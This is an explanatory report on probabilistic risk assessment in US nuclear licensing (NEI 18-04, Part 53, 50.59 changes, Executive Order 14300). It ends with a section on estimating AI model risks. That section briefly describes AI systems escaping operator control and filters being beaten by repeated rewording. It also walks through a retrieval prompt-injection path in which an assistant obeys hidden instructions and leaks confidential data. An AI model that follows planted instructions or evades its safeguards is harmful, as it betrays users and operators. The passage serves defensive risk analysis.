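This result depends heavily on the 1 percent failure probability for the air cooling. For a dose of 100 rem, the target allows a frequency of about 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so the design passes only if the air cooling fails less than 3.8 percent of the time. If the 1 percent is a mean with an error factor of 10, its 95th percentile is about 3.75 percent, just under that limit. Any serious uncertainty in the dose would then put the upper estimate over the target.

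Shared causes matter here too. If an earthquake that wrecked both the pumps and the ducts had a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, it would exceed the target by itself, no matter how reliable each was on an ordinary day.

### Limits on the total

When analysts compare sequences with the target one at a time, they can make a failing sequence pass by splitting it. For example, a sequence with a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and a dose of 100 rem is over the target, but if the analyst divides it into five variants, each with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶, all five pass. Grouping similar sequences into families makes this harder, but the analyst still decides what counts as similar.

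NEI 18-04 therefore adds three limits on the whole plant. The combined frequency of accidents and disturbances that give a dose above 0.1 rem at the site boundary must not exceed one per year. The other two limits are the NRC's safety goals, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year for fatal cancer. Designers have to check these two goals directly with a Level 3 PRA, because CDF and LERF may not apply to their reactors.

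### Three classes of equipment

The designer uses the same results to sort the plant's equipment into three classes. Safety-related equipment is what the designer chooses to rely on to keep design basis events within the target, or to keep rarer, severe accidents from becoming frequent enough to exceed it. The second class, "non-safety-related with special treatment", contains other equipment that is significant for risk or necessary for defense in depth. The third class contains all remaining equipment, which needs no special treatment.

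This resembles the sorting under 10 CFR 50.69, but an owner using that rule starts with equipment already classified as safety-related. Under NEI 18-04, the designer decides which equipment is safety-related, and the term has a different meaning than in the older regulations.

Before the invented reactor had air ducts, only the pumped system could prevent a large release after a loss of normal cooling, so it had to be safety-related. With the ducts, the designer can choose them as the safety-related way to remove heat and move the pumps to the middle safety class. The diesels that power the pumps can move too, because supporting equipment takes its class from the function it supports. This can save a lot of money, since pumps, diesels and switchgear need far more testing and maintenance than a duct.

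The pumps cannot drop to the lowest class because, without them, the severe sequence would again have a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and exceed the target. If the air cooling failed only once in 100,000 times, the plant would meet the target without the pumps, but the defense-in-depth review would probably still keep them in the middle class.

The designer checks the choice of safety-related equipment with a simpler, more pessimistic calculation. For each design basis event, the designer must show that the dose stays below 25 rem even if only the safety-related equipment works. In the example, the air ducts alone must therefore be enough to meet this limit.

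### The defense-in-depth review

A panel of the designer's own experts then reviews the plant's layers of protection. One guideline calls for at least two independent features to deal with each family of sequences. The panel also checks for excessive reliance on any single feature or programme and for uncertainties that the PRA does not quantify. It can ask for design changes, better analysis or more special treatment.

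With this review in place, the NRC concluded that designers using NEI 18-04 do not need the single-failure criterion. Designers who use another method must keep it or justify leaving it out. Two independent features protect against much of what the criterion was meant to prevent, and diversity can protect better than duplication, as the unrelated generator did at the two-diesel plant. But the panel works for the designer and makes largely qualitative judgements, whereas NRC reviewers could apply the old criterion without trusting a PRA.

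### What Part 53 requires

The NRC published the framework that Congress had requested, 10 CFR Part 53, on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the Licensing Modernization Project's approach is central to the framework. Part 53 is optional and open to all commercial fission reactors, including water-cooled ones. The older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain available.

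The rule has two main safety criteria. The first limits the dose from design basis accidents to 25 rem. The second, eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026), covers all other accidents that the applicant has to consider and sets no numerical limit. Applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the plant's overall risk, and meet objectives that are acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety".

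An earlier staff draft had written the safety goals' numerical health objectives into the rule, but in March 2024 the Commission told the staff to remove them. The goals are now one acceptable option, and applicants may propose others. *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) quotes the NRC's explanation that licensees need not continuously demonstrate that they are meeting the objectives.

The event categories also no longer have numerical boundaries. eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) defines an anticipated sequence as one expected to happen at least once in a plant's life, an unlikely one as "infrequent rather than rare", and a very unlikely one as rare. An applicant can use the boundaries in NEI 18-04 or defend different ones.

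Under eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* (2026), applicants must use the risk analysis to help choose which accidents to consider, classify equipment and judge defense in depth. The analysis must cover every operating state in which radioactive material could escape, and the licensee must update it at least every five years. Design basis accidents still need a separate, conservative analysis that credits only safety-related equipment.

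### What changed after the public comments

The NRC received 152 separate submissions on its October 2024 proposal, and dropped or weakened several disputed provisions:

- **PRA:** The proposal required a PRA. The final rule also accepts "other systematic risk evaluations", or a mixture of the two.
- **Aircraft:** Applicants no longer have to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft.
- **Codes and standards:** The requirement to use standards that the NRC has accepted now covers only safety-related equipment.
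- **Routine doses:** The NRC removed references to keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and relied on its general radiation rules.

The change to the PRA requirement helps developers of very small, simple reactors, for whom a full PRA may reveal too little to justify its cost. But the NRC will not accept a worst-case analysis alone, because it thinks pessimistic assumptions can hide which parts of a design matter most. Crude fire models cause the same problem at existing plants.

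The decision on aircraft is harder to defend on risk grounds. The NRC introduced the assessment in 2009, after the September 2001 attacks. It now argues that airport security and locked cockpits have made such attacks much less likely, and that applicants will study a wide range of hazards anyway. But a PRA works best for failures and natural events whose frequency analysts can estimate, and the frequency of deliberate attacks is harder to estimate because it depends on the attackers' choices. The NRC also acknowledges that Part 53 does not specifically require applicants to analyse an intentional act that causes large fires or explosions.

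The NRC rejected industry requests to delete the section on defense in depth. Under that section, applicants may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or programme to deal with accidents outside the design basis category. The NRC added the word "exclusively" to the final text and says the change reflects what it had originally intended.

### Arguments over the missing numbers

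Supporters mainly expect Part 53 to save time. In Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), NRC officials said they expected to approve designs within 18 months and that application costs could fall by half or more. A 2023 NRC draft analysis estimated net savings of $53.6 million to $68.2 million from a single applicant, shared between the applicant and the agency. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls the rule the most significant modernization of reactor licensing in decades, because developers no longer have to fit their designs to rules for large water-cooled reactors.

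The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the requirement for risk metrics was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the requirement was clear enough, noted that applicants could use the safety goals, and promised more guidance. This answers the objection for applicants who choose the goals, but for those who propose their own measure, the comparison with existing plants will depend on how the NRC judges each case.

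Some commenters who wanted more flexible licensing also objected to the rule's lack of numerical risk limits. They pointed out that the NRC had taken years to develop its existing risk measures, and thought it unrealistic to expect an applicant to invent one and get it approved within a single application. They predicted that applicants would use the NRC's safety goals instead. If so, the goals will govern most new reactors in practice without being part of the rule. The NRC disagreed that the goals would become a de facto requirement.

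The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that favours advanced reactors, took a middle position. It wanted to keep an overall measure of risk as one test among several, because this gives extra assurance that new plants are as safe as existing plants that meet the safety goals. Otherwise, a plant could satisfy many separate requirements without anyone adding up the remaining risk.

### Little evidence for new designs

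A developer of a new reactor can use some of the pooled failure records behind existing PRAs, but has much less data on how the reactor's particular coolant, fuel and layout behave together. One commenter proposed that small panels of specialists judge each new reactor type until it had operated for five to seven years, and that Part 53 apply only after that. The NRC agreed that first-of-a-kind designs would be hard to review, but thought early meetings with applicants and inspections during construction and operation could deal with most of the problem.

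Seven years of operation would reveal leaks, corrosion and other common problems, and would improve estimates of how often the plant loses its normal cooling. It would provide almost no direct evidence about severe accidents. By the 3/N rule, seven reactor-years without a severe accident give an upper bound on their frequency of about 0.4 per year, compared with the 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year calculated for the invented reactor.

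Passive features are especially hard to assess. Engineers can count how often a pump fails to start, but air ducts fail when they remove too little heat, perhaps because the outside air is hot, dirt has coated the surfaces or debris has narrowed an inlet. The forces that drive natural circulation are weak, so modest changes in these conditions can affect how much heat the ducts remove.

Engineers would need about 300 consecutive successful tests of the ducts to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 percent. Even then, tests on mild days would not show how the ducts perform in a heatwave after 30 years of use.

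Analysts therefore often calculate the failure probability from the physics. Suppose the invented reactor needs to lose 2.0 megawatts of heat, and the analyst's best estimate is that the ducts can remove 2.7. If the uncertainty in that estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 megawatts, the chance that the true figure is below 2.0 is about 1 percent. If the analyst is less confident in the computer model and uses a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance rises to about 4 percent and the design no longer meets the target, even though the best estimate has not changed.

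If the model overestimates the air flow, the ducts may carry too little air every time they are needed, at every plant built to the same design.

The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the NRC to bar plants from relying solely on inherent characteristics, such as a material's natural ability to carry heat, unless tests showed them to be at least as reliable as engineered equipment. The NRC agreed that credit for these characteristics needed limits. Under Part 53, applicants must support each feature with analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or some combination of these. This requirement is weaker than the group's proposal because the NRC could accept an analysis without a test that measures reliability.

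The standards for judging these PRAs are also new. When the NRC endorsed NEI 18-04 in 2020, it had not endorsed any PRA standard for reactors not cooled by water, and said its staff would work out how to review each application. It later issued Regulatory Guide 1.247, on what makes such a PRA acceptable, for trial use, and the guide still had that status after a revision in August 2026. Reviewers of existing plants have had an endorsed standard and a peer-review system for much longer, and at Monticello they still found credits the owner had not justified.

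### Kemmerer and the first users

TerraPower has taken the new method furthest with its plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor is cooled by liquid sodium, can lose its decay heat to the surrounding air, and relies on functional containment instead of a traditional containment building. TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024 under the old Part 50, using NEI 18-04 to choose which accidents to analyze and to classify the equipment. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, and the Commission authorized the permit in March 2026, weeks before Part 53 took effect.

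The permit shows that the NRC will accept a plant designed around this method. It is weaker evidence that the calculated frequencies are right, because a construction permit requires only a preliminary safety analysis. TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate the reactor, and must submit a final analysis of the completed design to get it. By then it will have spent heavily on construction, so if a passive feature performed worse than expected in a test, dealing with the problem would cost much more than it would have at the design stage.

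Kemmerer also shows that developers can use the method without Part 53. According to Morgan Lewis, the new rule's main advantage for them is that they no longer need specific exemptions to do so. In March 2026 an NRC official told Nuclear News that several developers had expressed interest in using Part 53. The Breakthrough Institute regards whether they choose to use it as the rule's next test. A developer that has already prepared an application under Part 50 has less to gain from switching, particularly while the NRC has yet to show which risk measures it will accept other than the safety goals.

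## 1999–2026: changes that licensees may approve themselves

TerraPower at Kemmerer, like the owner of Monticello, had to convince NRC staff before it could rely on its risk estimates. Most changes at a running plant are never sent to the staff for review. Owners regularly replace worn parts, move cables and rewrite procedures, and a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets them make minor changes without asking the NRC. Since the NRC revised it in 1999, the rule has not let owners use a PRA to decide which changes are minor. In July 2026 the agency proposed to let them do so.

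### What counts as minor

Every plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and analyses the prescribed accidents. Under 50.59, an owner may depart from that description without prior approval unless the change alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four cover "more than minimal" increases in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. The others cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, changes to the design limits of barriers such as the fuel cladding, and departures from the report's methods of analysis. The owner keeps records for inspectors and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

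Before 1999, an owner needed approval for a change if the probability of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". Read literally, this covered even a slight increase, and owners applied the rule inconsistently. The 1999 revision allowed minimal increases without approval, but owners could not use PRA results to show that an increase was minimal. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the notice for the July proposal, the commissioners thought owners might be able to use PRA results this way once the agency had developed the necessary regulatory infrastructure. In 1999 there was still no agreed standard for judging a PRA.

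Owners have relied instead on engineering judgement and rules of thumb. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline for the rule, NEI 96-07, an increase is more than minimal if a calculation shows that a component's chance of malfunctioning would more than double. The same threshold applies however much the component matters. Tripling the failure probability of the minor valve in the earlier sorting example would add only 6 × 10⁻⁹ to the plant's CDF, yet the change would fail the test. Raising each diesel's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.09 would pass, although it would add 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than the NRC normally accepts even after a full review. Another criterion might still stop the diesel change.

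### Repair times from the plant's own model

The NRC has been more willing to let owners use PRA results to set limits in the technical specifications. One such limit is the completion time, which is how long an owner has to restore required equipment before having to start shutting the reactor down. For a diesel generator, it is commonly 72 hours. An owner who wants a longer fixed time needs a licence amendment. Since 2007, when South Texas received the first approval, the NRC has also granted amendments that let owners calculate completion times themselves, based on what is out of service at the time.

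Owners usually follow another Nuclear Energy Institute guideline, NEI 06-09. The owner must restore the equipment before the outage has added 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage or 10⁻⁶ to the probability of a large early release, and always within 30 days. If the outage will add more than a tenth of either amount, the owner must take precautions, such as keeping other work away from the remaining diesel. The owner may not voluntarily put the plant into a state where the CDF reaches 10⁻³ per year or the LERF reaches 10⁻⁴ per year.

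At the two-diesel plant, blackouts normally cause core damage at a rate of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ per year. With one diesel out for maintenance, the rate rises by 1.365 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The added probability of core damage therefore reaches the 10⁻⁵ limit after 10⁻⁵ ÷ (1.365 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.073 years, or about 27 days. The limit for large early releases is reached at the same time, because one in ten of these accidents leads to such a release. The owner needs to take precautions if the work will last more than 2.7 days.

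The result depends on why the diesel is out and on what the model assumes:

| Situation | Core-damage rate with one diesel out | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 27 days |
| The diesel broke, and the other may have the same fault | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 days |
| Planned maintenance, but operators fail to restore power 30 percent of the time | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 days |

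In the second row, the breakdown is evidence of a shared cause. A diesel at this plant has a total failure probability of about 0.052, of which the shared cause accounts for 0.002, so when one diesel fails there is a 4 percent chance that the same cause has disabled both. Until the owner rules this out, it must include the possibility in its calculation or take extra precautions.

The owner also has to recalculate if something else fails. Suppose that on day 10 of planned maintenance, the plant loses equipment that the operators would use to restore power, and their chance of failing to restore it rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The outage has already used 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ of the allowed 10⁻⁵. At the new rate, the remainder would be used up in about three days, so the owner has until day 13 instead of day 27.

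The limit of 10⁻⁵ is 20 times the one suggested in the guidance on technical specifications that NRC officials had at the time of Davis-Besse. That older limit, 5 × 10⁻⁷, would allow this diesel to be out for only 32 hours. It was meant for fixed times, which apply whatever else is wrong with the plant, whereas a calculated time reflects the plant's actual condition. But an owner who used the full 27 days twice in one year would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, so the programme requires owners to check periodically that their extended outages together stay within the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174.

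A similar programme, which the NRC first approved for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania in 2006, covers test intervals. Each change may raise the CDF by at most 10⁻⁶, and all the changes together by at most 10⁻⁵. The less frequent diesel tests considered earlier would raise it by 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the first limit, so the owner would have to apply to the NRC. A smaller extension that raised each diesel's failure probability only to 0.053 would add 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is within that limit. A panel at the plant must also approve each new interval, and the owner then monitors how the equipment performs.

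### Executive Order 14300 and the July proposal

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. Among other things, the order called for "data-backed thresholds" that would focus safety assessments on credible, realistic risks.

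The NRC announced its main proposal for reactors on 1 July 2026 and published it on 16 July. It is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026), and covers construction, siting, emergency planning, fuel and licence renewal as well as self-approved changes. In the announcement (NRC, 2026), chairman Ho Nieh said the agency's rules had not kept pace with new technologies and energy needs, and that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC estimated that the proposal would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion in total, or $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year. These figures are for the whole package, not just the change to 50.59.

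For 50.59, the NRC argues that PRAs have matured since 1999 and that it already accepts them in many other decisions. An owner could use one to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of a malfunction. The other six criteria would still apply. The owner would need a PRA that fully covers the change and that the NRC found acceptable in an earlier application, and would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins.

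The new test would help the owner with the minor valve, whose change fails the doubling test but hardly affects the CDF. Because the new test would be optional, it would not stop the owner with the diesels, who could keep using the doubling test.

### "Minimal" as a number

The numerical limits are in draft guidance. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards set them out in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), its letter to Nieh of 24 July. They are half the limits for a "very small" increase under Regulatory Guide 1.174:

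| | Self-approved under the proposal | Very small, with NRC review | Small, with NRC review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCDF per reactor-year | Below 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| ΔLERF per reactor-year | Below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Total CDF | Below 10⁻⁴ | No fixed limit | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| Total LERF | Below 10⁻⁵ | No fixed limit | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Largest changes that add up to a ΔCDF of 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 10 | 1 |

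The self-approved route has stricter criteria than the route for very small reviewed changes, because the allowed increase is smaller and the owner must also know its plant's total. But Monticello's owner estimated the plant's ΔCDF at 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the proposed limit. NRC staff rejected some of the owner's credits and estimated it as high as 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. (Monticello could not have used 50.59 for its leak tests, and its ΔLERF was also far too high.) An increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is also smaller than a PRA can reliably resolve.

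The requirement for a previously accepted PRA addresses only part of this concern. As with Monticello's fire model, the NRC may accept part of a PRA for one purpose without checking that it is accurate enough to measure an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The advisory committee thinks decades of peer review at operating plants can ease such concerns. This is reasonable for faults that reviewers can find by comparing a model with the standard, but less reasonable for optimistic credits in a calculation that nobody outside the company has checked.

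### Many small changes

If the owner of the two-diesel plant fits cheaper starting equipment that raises each diesel's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0515, ΔCDF is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ and ΔLERF is 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, both just within the limits. Twenty such changes raise each diesel's failure probability to 0.08 and the CDF by 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Calculating each change from the original model gives a total increase of only 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, because that model leaves out the earlier changes to both diesels. If the owner updates its PRA after every change, each step adds slightly more than the last, and the fifth fails the test. The protection against gradual deterioration therefore depends on how current the owner keeps its PRA.

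The limit on total CDF is a weaker check. A plant with the median CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could make 100 of the largest permitted changes before reaching 10⁻⁴. The programme for test intervals also caps the combined increase at 10⁻⁵, but the committee's letter mentions no such cap for changes under 50.59.

Core damage frequency can also obscure an increase in how often disturbances occur, which the existing criteria cover. Suppose a change doubles the frequency of a disturbance from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, and the plant's backup systems are so good that only one such disturbance in a million damages the core. ΔCDF is 10⁻⁷ a year, so the increase would count as minimal. The plant would be relying more on its backup systems and less on preventing disturbances, and the owner would have to decide whether that provides acceptable defense in depth.

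The advisory committee supports the 50.59 change overall and welcomes less "excessive conservatism" where there are good reasons to reduce it. Its main criticism is that the draft guide explains in detail what makes a PRA acceptable and how large an increase in risk may be, but gives little help in judging whether a change preserves defense in depth and safety margins. Licensees must document and justify their conclusion that it does. NRC staff check these largely qualitative judgements when a licensee applies under Regulatory Guide 1.174, but under the proposal the licensee, which benefits from the change, would make the first judgement itself.

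The committee recommends that NRC staff concentrate on these judgements when they first audit or inspect self-approved changes, and revise the guidance if necessary. Staff could find through audits that owners are misreading the guidance, but only after the owners have made the changes. The delay matters little for a procedure that the owner can change back in a day, but it matters more for equipment that would be expensive to replace.

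### Which accidents a plant must withstand

The proposal would also define which events belong in the design basis of a new reactor. The NRC has traditionally taken these events from a list in its review plan for large water-cooled reactors. The draft guidance sorts them by the frequency of the initiating event:

| Frequency per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design basis | Pessimistic, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
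| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond design basis | Realistic, with credit for any equipment the event leaves working |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another rule requires it |

The NRC justifies the middle category by its experience with station blackouts and with control rods that fail to shut down the reactor. Plants have adequately handled both without treating them as design basis accidents, and the rules on both would stay in force. The new definitions would be required for applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule takes effect, and optional for existing plants.

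The NRC compares these thresholds with the upper 95 percent bound on the frequency, not the mean, so uncertainty makes the treatment stricter. Suppose two kinds of pipe rupture each have a mean frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The first has an error factor of 3, so its upper bound is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ and it is beyond the design basis. The second has an error factor of 10, so its upper bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the plant must treat it as a design basis event.

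Under NEI 18-04, the method TerraPower used, designers sort whole accident sequences instead of initiating events. The NRC chose initiating events so that applicants under the older licensing rules would not need a full PRA. The committee considers the approach workable but warns that designers could confuse the two schemes because they use some of the same terms differently. It also suggests setting limits on the consequences of events in each category, since risk depends on both frequency and consequences.

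The committee also disputes the draft guidance's statement that any plant complying with the older licensing rules inherently has adequate defense in depth. It accepts this for large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC developed those rules from experience with such reactors. It wants a separate assessment for a reactor with a new coolant and passive safety systems, unless the NRC can explain why none is necessary.

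### Alternative criteria and modelling programmes

Applicants and licensees could also propose their own risk-informed or performance-based criteria in place of limits in the regulations, which now requires an exemption. They could depart from the general design criteria if they gave their reasons in the application. For example, designers would no longer have to analyze the sudden ejection of a control rod if they could justify a different accident as the test of the systems that control the nuclear reaction. Unlike changes under 50.59, these alternatives would still need NRC approval. Applicants would have to consider the cumulative effect of all their alternatives and show that defense in depth and margins remain adequate. The committee supports this part of the proposal.

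The NRC would do less review of computer models. Suppose a plant's safety report lists a peak containment pressure of 55 pounds per square inch (psi) after the worst pipe break, against a limit of 60. A newer model predicts 48. The newer model may be more accurate, but it also gives the owner 7 psi more margin to use up in later changes. Under the 1999 rule, an owner generally needs approval to switch models unless the NRC has already approved the new one for the same use. The NRC now thinks this requirement discourages owners from adopting better models.

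Under the proposal, the NRC would instead approve an owner's programme for establishing that models are credible. Such a programme consists of verifying that the software solves its equations correctly, validating the models against measurements, and estimating the remaining uncertainty. The owner could then change models within the programme's scope without further approval. The checks would have to be more rigorous where errors would matter more, and the NRC would have to approve the programme for the particular method. The agency cites a similar shift at the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued guidance on model credibility in 2023.

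The NRC expects these programmes to be especially useful for advanced reactors, whose designers could improve their models as operating data came in. The committee thinks these designers may find the programmes hard to use, because they mostly lack the test data and operating experience that validation requires. Both can be right, since a new design would gain little at first and more after some years of operation. Established suppliers of water-cooled reactors could benefit at once.

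### Outside criticism and the committee's smaller role

Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the NRC, support efficient, risk-informed rules but doubted that the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of all the changes under the executive order. In their September letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They did not discuss 50.59, and their most specific objections were to new radiation protection rules, but two of their 17 requests also apply to changes that licensees approve themselves. They asked how the NRC would detect unintended consequences and what would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed.

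The advisory committee warned of gaps and contradictions between the changes in the July package, because the NRC had written so many so quickly. It asked staff to look for these problems during the comment period.

The committee will have less to review. In the executive order, the White House told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's reviews of licensing on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC announced a rule to this effect on 12 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The agency issued it as a direct final rule, using a shortened procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The committee's chairman,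 Greg Halnon, who had signed the July letter, said the rule reflected the committee's mission.

The committee was already working roughly this way in July, when it limited its letter to the novel or noteworthy parts of five topics. It still found the gap in the guidance on defense in depth, so it can still offer useful criticism in a narrower role. But it did not comment on other parts of the package, such as emergency planning and licence renewal.

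### Status of the proposals

The July proposal was not yet final in late October 2026, and until it is, owners must continue to apply 50.59 without the new PRA test. Comments closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the planned publication date for the final rule, three months after the order's deadline. On 22 October the NRC finalized a separate rule on using test data from government demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

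The rule proposed in September 2026 is a separate one. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the two under different titles and docket numbers, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the September rule. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), the September rule covers subjects including earthquake design, control-room staffing, decommissioning and the reporting of defects. It would also change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants, which the agency might need to do if it later decided that owners had approved too much themselves.

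## 2023–2026: how the risks of AI models are estimated

Unlike owners of nuclear plants, developers of AI models have no accepted risk model to start from. Researchers have begun to build risk models, mostly for large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to write, program and carry out tasks.

The estimates mainly address misuse and loss of control. In misuse, someone uses a model to do damage, for instance by breaking into a company's computers or making a biological weapon. In loss of control, an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Misuse is easier to estimate because there are some records of computer attacks from long before criminals had AI, while a large-scale loss of control has no precedent.

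### Capabilities, safeguards and harm

A capability score measures what a model can do in a test, such as the share of hacking exercises it solves. A safeguard test measures how often a refusal or a filter stops a harmful request. Neither is an estimate of harm, which would be expressed in deaths or dollars per year. Touzet and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk, and treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. The nuclear equivalent of a capability is the radioactive material in a reactor core. The amount of material limits how much harm is possible but does not determine how often material escapes.

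Safeguard test results are also hard to convert into estimates of harm. Suppose a filter blocks 98 percent of harmful requests in a test. If every rewording of a request has an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. But a filter could get the same test result by always blocking some kinds of request and always missing others, in which case an attacker who needs a blocked kind never succeeds. An analyst would also have to know how many people try, what they could have done without the model and how much damage each success causes.

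### What developers measure and what they judge

Since 2023, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that require them to add safeguards if a model's test results pass a capability threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes these thresholds as mostly qualitative. For example, a developer may promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, without defining how much uplift is meaningful.

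The reports that developers publish with new models have a similar gap. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o1 model. In that report, OpenAI rated o1 as riskier than the previous model and included many measurements of biological capability, but did not translate them into real-world risk. Developers thus measure test performance, but use judgement to decide how much danger that performance implies and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

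A developer can set out this judgement in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer might argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, or that the safeguards would prevent it. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 percent. Developers can also define the stated use so narrowly that important risks fall outside it.

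Jackson and colleagues suggest using risk models to supply some of the evidence in safety cases, which are not meant to cover every risk or to calculate likelihoods. A calculation would then support a claim such as "an attack of this kind is unlikely".

### Adapting PRA to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, published their version of PRA in April 2025, with a spreadsheet for carrying it out. The assessor first looks for hazards in four areas: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor imagines it at its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers both harmful things the system might do well and useful things it might do badly. In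 more thorough versions, the assessor then looks for combinations. For example, a system that reasons well, knows a lot about computer security and has privileged access to a network could plan attacks that would be impossible without all three.

The assessor then traces a path from each hazard to a harm. Suppose an AI assistant adds outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. When a user later asks an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can work forwards from the assistant's ability to add documents, much as reactor analysts do with event trees, or backwards from the leak, much as they do with fault trees.

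Next, the assessor estimates how likely the path is by multiplying conditional probabilities. If there is a 0.5 chance that a system has a dangerous capability, a 0.1 chance that someone then misuses it and a 0.02 chance that the misuse causes the harm, the result is 0.001 for the period under assessment. The assessor converts this into one of nine likelihood levels, the highest for probabilities of at least 1 in 10 and the lowest for those below 1 in 10¹². Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

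The method uses broad bands because AI lacks the kind of data used in a reactor PRA. A neural network does not divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates. Its behaviour can change with an update, and it may cause harm in ways its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore prefer rough coverage of many risks to a precise analysis of a few, and require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions.

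Assessors also combine results differently than in a reactor PRA. A CDF is a sum, but the AI report card shows only the highest risk level in each group of hazards, so a system with 50 serious scenarios can get the same rating as a system with one. If assessors still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest estimate, whereas the NRC wants realistic estimates.

Broad likelihood bands make it hard to see the effect of a safeguard. If a band covers a factor of ten, and a scenario's likelihood is equally likely to be anywhere in it on a logarithmic scale, halving that likelihood would leave the scenario in the same band about 70 percent of the time. The method is therefore better suited to finding neglected risks than to measuring moderate improvements. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, its spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and expert reviewers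 had recommended training exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates.

### Guarantees and probabilities

Touzet and colleagues focus more on how regulators would use such estimates. In one arrangement they propose, regulators would require developers to model the paths from hazards to harms, including dependencies between steps. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before allowing deployment. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

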